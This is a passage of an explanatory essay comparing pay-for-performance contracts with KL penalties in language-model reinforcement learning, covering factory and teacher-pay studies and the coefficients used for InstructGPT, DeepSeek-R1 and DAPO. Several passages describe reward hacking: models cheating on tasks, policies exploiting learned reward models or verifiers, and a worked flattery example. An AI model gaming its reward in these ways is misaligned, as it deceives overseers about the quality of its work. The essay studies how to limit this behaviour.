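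The lowest hacking rates in these experiments came from a KL penalty applied to the prompt rather than the response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) penalizes the KL divergence between the trained model's and the reference model's word-by-word predictions on the text of the prompt. On three tasks where ordinary training led to cheating in up to 100 percent of cases, this penalty kept the rate under 3 percent, with accuracy as good or better. It does not directly limit K, which measures divergence in the responses. The paper argues that models learn to cheat largely by changing how they represent the task. A designer who monitored only K would not see that change.

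## How firms set slopes and laboratories set KL coefficients

Firms and AI laboratories have to choose incentives without being able to observe true value. If the contract reading describes their choices, both should set steeper incentives when their measure tracks true value more closely. A firm would pay more per unit of measured performance, and a laboratory would lower β or drop the KL penalty.

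### How firms pay

Some firms' practices fit the rule. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of the electronics industry, where firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when part of a salesperson's performance was hard to measure. They also observe that a publication may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. A word count is equally accurate for both, but presumably misses more of the reporter's job.

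*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar pattern in a field experiment at five manufacturers in Fujian, China. The factories tended to pay piece rates where workers made the main products individually, and hourly wages where teams or production lines made them. Each worker's output is easier to identify when products are made individually.

The experiment tested how 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices responded to a steeper slope. Managers counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5 percent of items for quality and didn't record who had made them. For about a day, each worker could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and for another day the same worker received only a letter of encouragement. During the experiment, inspectors secretly checked every item.

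Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised output by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent. Defects were rare, so the increase in the defect rate was small in absolute terms. Workers made 0.9 percent of the possible defects before the experiment, 1.2 percent with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus. Output net of defects still rose. The firms might not have profited, however, because the bonus added about 40 percent to base pay and a faulty alarm could cost far more than a good one earns.

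Nearly all of the response came from workers on hourly wages, whose output rose by 29.0 percent and whose defect rate rose by 97.0 percent. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7 percent more, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already close to their limits. Similarly, lowering the KL coefficient barely changes a tilted policy once nearly all its responses earn the top reward.

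### Too weak or too strong

The factory experiment held the measure fixed and changed the slope. *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts* (Nuno-Ledesma, 2020) varied both in a laboratory experiment with 88 university students. Each student chose how much effort to put into two tasks, and a computer played the employer. The measure was closely aligned with true value for one group and badly misaligned for the other. Each group worked under the slope that Baker's formula gave as best for it, and also under the other group's slope.

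| | Mild misalignment | Severe misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between measure and value | 17.1° | 70.8° |
| Best slope | 5.47 | 1.88 |
| Wrong slope | 1.88 | 5.47 |
| Predicted fall in profit from the wrong slope | 161 | 650 |
| Estimated fall in profit | 89 | 430 |

The students' efforts moved in the directions the theory predicts. Nuno-Ledesma argues that the last row helps explain why weak incentives are so common, because an employer who sets the slope too low loses relatively little when measure and value are well aligned.

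However, much of the difference between the columns comes from the design. In Baker's model, setting the slope Δ above or below its best value causes a loss of |g|²Δ²/2. Here Δ was 3.59 in both groups, but the measure's weights were (3, 4) in the mild case, giving |g|² = 25, and (10, 2) in the severe case, giving |g|² = 104. That alone makes the loss about four times as large in the severe case.

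The better argument for weak incentives is that students on the low slope in the mild group worked harder than their pay justified. They chose efforts of about 8.6 and 10.1, where the model predicted 5.65 and 7.53, so profit fell by 89 points instead of 161. This advantage does not apply to a tilted policy, which at a given β moves exactly as far as the reward justifies.

### Two programs for teachers

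Schools are a harder test because nobody can compute the angle between exam scores and what pupils learn. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a Kenyan program that offered prizes to teachers in 50 schools, chosen at random from 100. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary. They went to teachers at the schools whose pupils had the highest or most improved average scores on district exams.

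To discourage schools from leaving out weak pupils, the formula gave a pupil who missed a multiple-choice exam a score of 15. Guessing would earn about 25, so a school could raise its average by entering a pupil who had learned nothing. By the second year, scores on the prize formula were 0.215 standard deviations higher than in the comparison schools, and about two-thirds of that gain came from more pupils taking the exams. There was no gain on a separate exam that didn't count toward prizes, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that the program's effects on the two exams differed. Teachers held more test-preparation sessions, but they didn't come to school more often or assign more homework. The gain on the formula disappeared after the program ended.

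This is close to what opponents of test-based pay would expect, but an Indian program had very different results. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) compared 100 schools with individual bonuses, 100 with bonuses shared by the whole school, and 100 with neither. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average scores, above a threshold of 5 points in the first year. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language.

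The pupils also did better in science and social studies, which did not count toward teachers' bonuses. A five-year follow-up, *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011), found gains of 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language among pupils who had spent all of primary school under individual teacher bonuses.

The size of the incentive can't easily explain the contrast. The Indian bonus averaged about 3 percent of annual pay, and the Kenyan prizes, which about half of the eligible schools won, were worth roughly 2 to 4 percent. The performance measures differed more. In India, outside teams ran the tests and checked pupils' identities, some questions tested familiar ideas in unfamiliar forms, and a pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress.

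Muralidharan and Sundararaman add two explanations about the job itself. The first is that teachers were doing little to begin with. An earlier survey of Indian schools had found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. The second is that preparing pupils for exams may not differ much from ordinary good teaching in India, so there was less for the bonus to crowd out.

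The Indian result counts against the simple warning that paying for test scores harms whatever the tests miss. It is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which allows a steep slope when teaching one subject helps with another. But that flexibility makes the model hard to test, because an economist who sees the results first can always infer from them whether the tasks competed. A fair test would require judging whether the tasks compete before seeing how teachers responded.

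Firms can also add measures instead of changing the slope. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*, a review of this research, notes that they often do this in response to neglected tasks. AI laboratories do this too.

### Published KL coefficients

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on a reward learned from people. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 training prompts. The best KL coefficients were around 0.01 to 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. A separate term, which kept training the model on its original kind of text, was meant to repair losses on standard language tasks. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the purpose of the KL penalty as reducing overoptimization of the reward model.

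The measure had a known fault. Labelers prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, then reversed that order in the final evaluations. A higher β would have limited how far the policy moved toward helpfulness at the expense of truth, but only a different reward could have changed the order of priorities.

DeepSeek used a much lower coefficient, 0.001, to train the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A rule-based program set the reward for the first model, R1-Zero. It compared answers to mathematics problems with the known solution, ran code against tests, and checked that the reasoning appeared in the right format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs and retraining them would take a lot of computing power. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with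 the current policy every 400 steps.

DAPO, a training recipe that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, also used checkable answers and removed the KL penalty altogether. The paper calls the penalty unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can end up far from where it started.

| Training | Reward | β | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Learned from human rankings | About 0.01–0.02 worked best | Fixed |
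| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | Rules | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage, 2025 | Rules, plus a score for keeping to one language | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| DAPO, 2025 | Rules | 0 | None |

*CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, still uses a KL penalty to prevent degraded language, format drift and outputs that exploit the reward.

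### Does a better measure explain the lower penalty?

The table appears to fit the prediction. Laboratories lowered β, and then dropped it, as they moved from a learned reward to one that a program could check. There is also good reason to expect this, because the penalty is partly meant to keep the policy close to the reward model's training data, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes. A program that compares a final number with an answer key has no training data, and it is as accurate on an unfamiliar solution as on a familiar one.

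But the drop looks too large for accuracy alone to explain. The earlier rule for small λ sets β equal to κ, the designer's own loss per nat, divided by the true value gained per extra point of reward. If κ stayed the same and a point from a checker added a full point of true value, a drop from 0.01 or 0.02 to 0.001 would imply that a point of the learned reward added only 5 to 10 percent as much. A rare exploit could justify a larger drop than the rule suggests, but a fall in κ is at least as plausible.

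DAPO's reason amounts to a claim about κ. Suppose that learning to reason at length changes a model's output by an average of 0.05 nats per token, or 500 nats over a 10,000-token answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the KL penalty would be 10 points at a β of 0.02 and half a point at a β of 0.001. Most of the change may be harmless, since it consists of checking steps and trying alternatives. A designer would then want a low β even if the checker were no more accurate than a reward model.

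DeepSeek's own training offers a more direct comparison because it used both kinds of reward. The second stage of R1's training lasted 1,700 steps and added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this stage kept most of the earlier settings, apparently including β. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

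When the measure got worse, DeepSeek shortened the training instead of raising the penalty. That choice fits a broader version of the prediction, that designers should optimize a poor measure less, but it doesn't support reading β as the slope they adjust. It is also consistent with Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which a KL penalty acted much like early stopping.

DeepSeek also adjusted the measures it used for rewards. When training the helpfulness model, it balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses to make the model less likely to reward length. R1-Zero had learned to solve difficult problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which the rules did not penalize. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, as a firm might add a quality score to a piece rate, and accepted slightly lower performance.

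Clipping is another possible substitute for the penalty. It removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set factor before the model generates fresh responses. DeepSeek used an unusually loose limit in R1's first stage, 11 times the old probability, and reported that a tighter one hurt performance. Clipping restricts only how far the policy moves from one batch to the next, so it can keep training stable while still letting the policy move any distance from its starting point over thousands of batches.

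Saving memory could explain why a laboratory would remove a small penalty that was having little effect. To calculate the penalty, it has to run the reference model on every response, and storing a reference model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 140 gigabytes. But the memory required is the same whether the reward comes from a learned model or a checker, and whether β is 0.001 or 0.02, so it can't explain why the penalty was having little effect in the first place.

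Checkable rewards are also imperfect measures, as the experiments with planted exploits showed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that a KL penalty keeps such hacks rare if the reference policy seldom uses them and the trained policy stays close to it. For example, if the reference policy hacks once in 1,000 responses, a policy within 0.1 nats of it can hack at most about 4 percent of the time. At 6.9 nats, it can hack every time. Reasoning models that move hundreds of nats from the reference would get no protection from this bound, so removing a very weak penalty loses little protection.

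A weak penalty may still affect which correct answers a model gives. Without a penalty, the objective in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not depend on the starting model, which the paper warns can lead to catastrophic forgetting. Every policy that always answers correctly is then equally good, including one that gives the same proof in the same words each time. With any positive β, however small, the best policy keeps the reference policy's proportions among the correct answers. A β of 0.001 and a β of 0 can therefore have quite different optimal policies, even though neither penalizes hacking much. Real training may not reach that optimum, however, and Chen and colleagues found that a penalty usually made little difference to forgetting.

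The evidence from laboratories supports the prediction only loosely. Designers optimize learned rewards more cautiously than checkable ones, but they do so through their choice of reward and training length at least as much as through β.

### Why published coefficients can't be compared

Even comparing 0.02 with 0.001 assumes that the two numbers are in the same units. Only the ratio of β to the reward scale matters, as with the clerk's b and c. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) calls this ratio the relative penalty scale.

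DeepSeek's method, GRPO, rescales rewards separately for each question. It samples 16 answers, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. If half of the 16 are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a β of 0.001 is equivalent to 0.0005 on the original scale. If only one is correct, it is equivalent to 0.00024. The effective slope is therefore about twice as steep on the harder question, even though the checker is no more accurate there and nothing in the contract model justifies a steeper slope.

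The penalty can also have different units. *CatalyticMLLM* averages the log-probability differences over the tokens in a response, while other methods sum them. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a coefficient of 0.1 on the average equals one of 0.0001 on the sum. A laboratory that copied the coefficient without the averaging would make the penalty 1,000 times as strong.

Then there is the formula for estimating KL distance from a sampled response. With p for the response's probability under the current policy and q for its probability under the reference, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the log ratio, ln(p/q). DeepSeek uses

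q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

If the policy flatters 90 percent of the time and the reference policy does so half the time, the log ratio is 0.588 for a flattering response and −1.609 for a plain one. DeepSeek's formula gives 0.143 and 2.391, respectively. Both measures average 0.368 nats, the correct KL distance, when each response is weighted by how often the policy produces it.

The two can still train different policies, because an optimizer follows the gradient of the penalty and not its value. If the program subtracts β ln(p/q) from each response's reward, the optimizer follows the gradient of K. DeepSeek instead adds its formula to the objective as a separate term and differentiates it. On responses from the current policy, the average gradient of that term is the gradient of KL(q‖p), the divergence in the opposite direction. With β at 0.5 and a reward of 1 for flattery, the best policy under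 DeepSeek's method flatters 80.9 percent of the time instead of 88.1 percent.

Differentiating the log ratio in the same way would be worse. Its gradient averages to zero over the current policy's responses because probabilities sum to one, so β would have no effect on average.

Resetting the reference policy makes the published β still harder to interpret. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps in 26 stretches of 400, with KL distance measured from a new reference in each stretch. If every stretch had reached its optimum with the same rewards, the final policy would have been the optimum for the original reference with a β of 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. Training doesn't reach those optima, and resetting the reference and lowering β gave different results in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so the true equivalent β is unknown.

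More useful figures would be the KL distance between the final policy and the original model, measured over whole responses, and the spread of rewards on a typical prompt. Together they would show how far a laboratory let its policy move and how strong the reward incentive to move was, whichever estimator it used during training.
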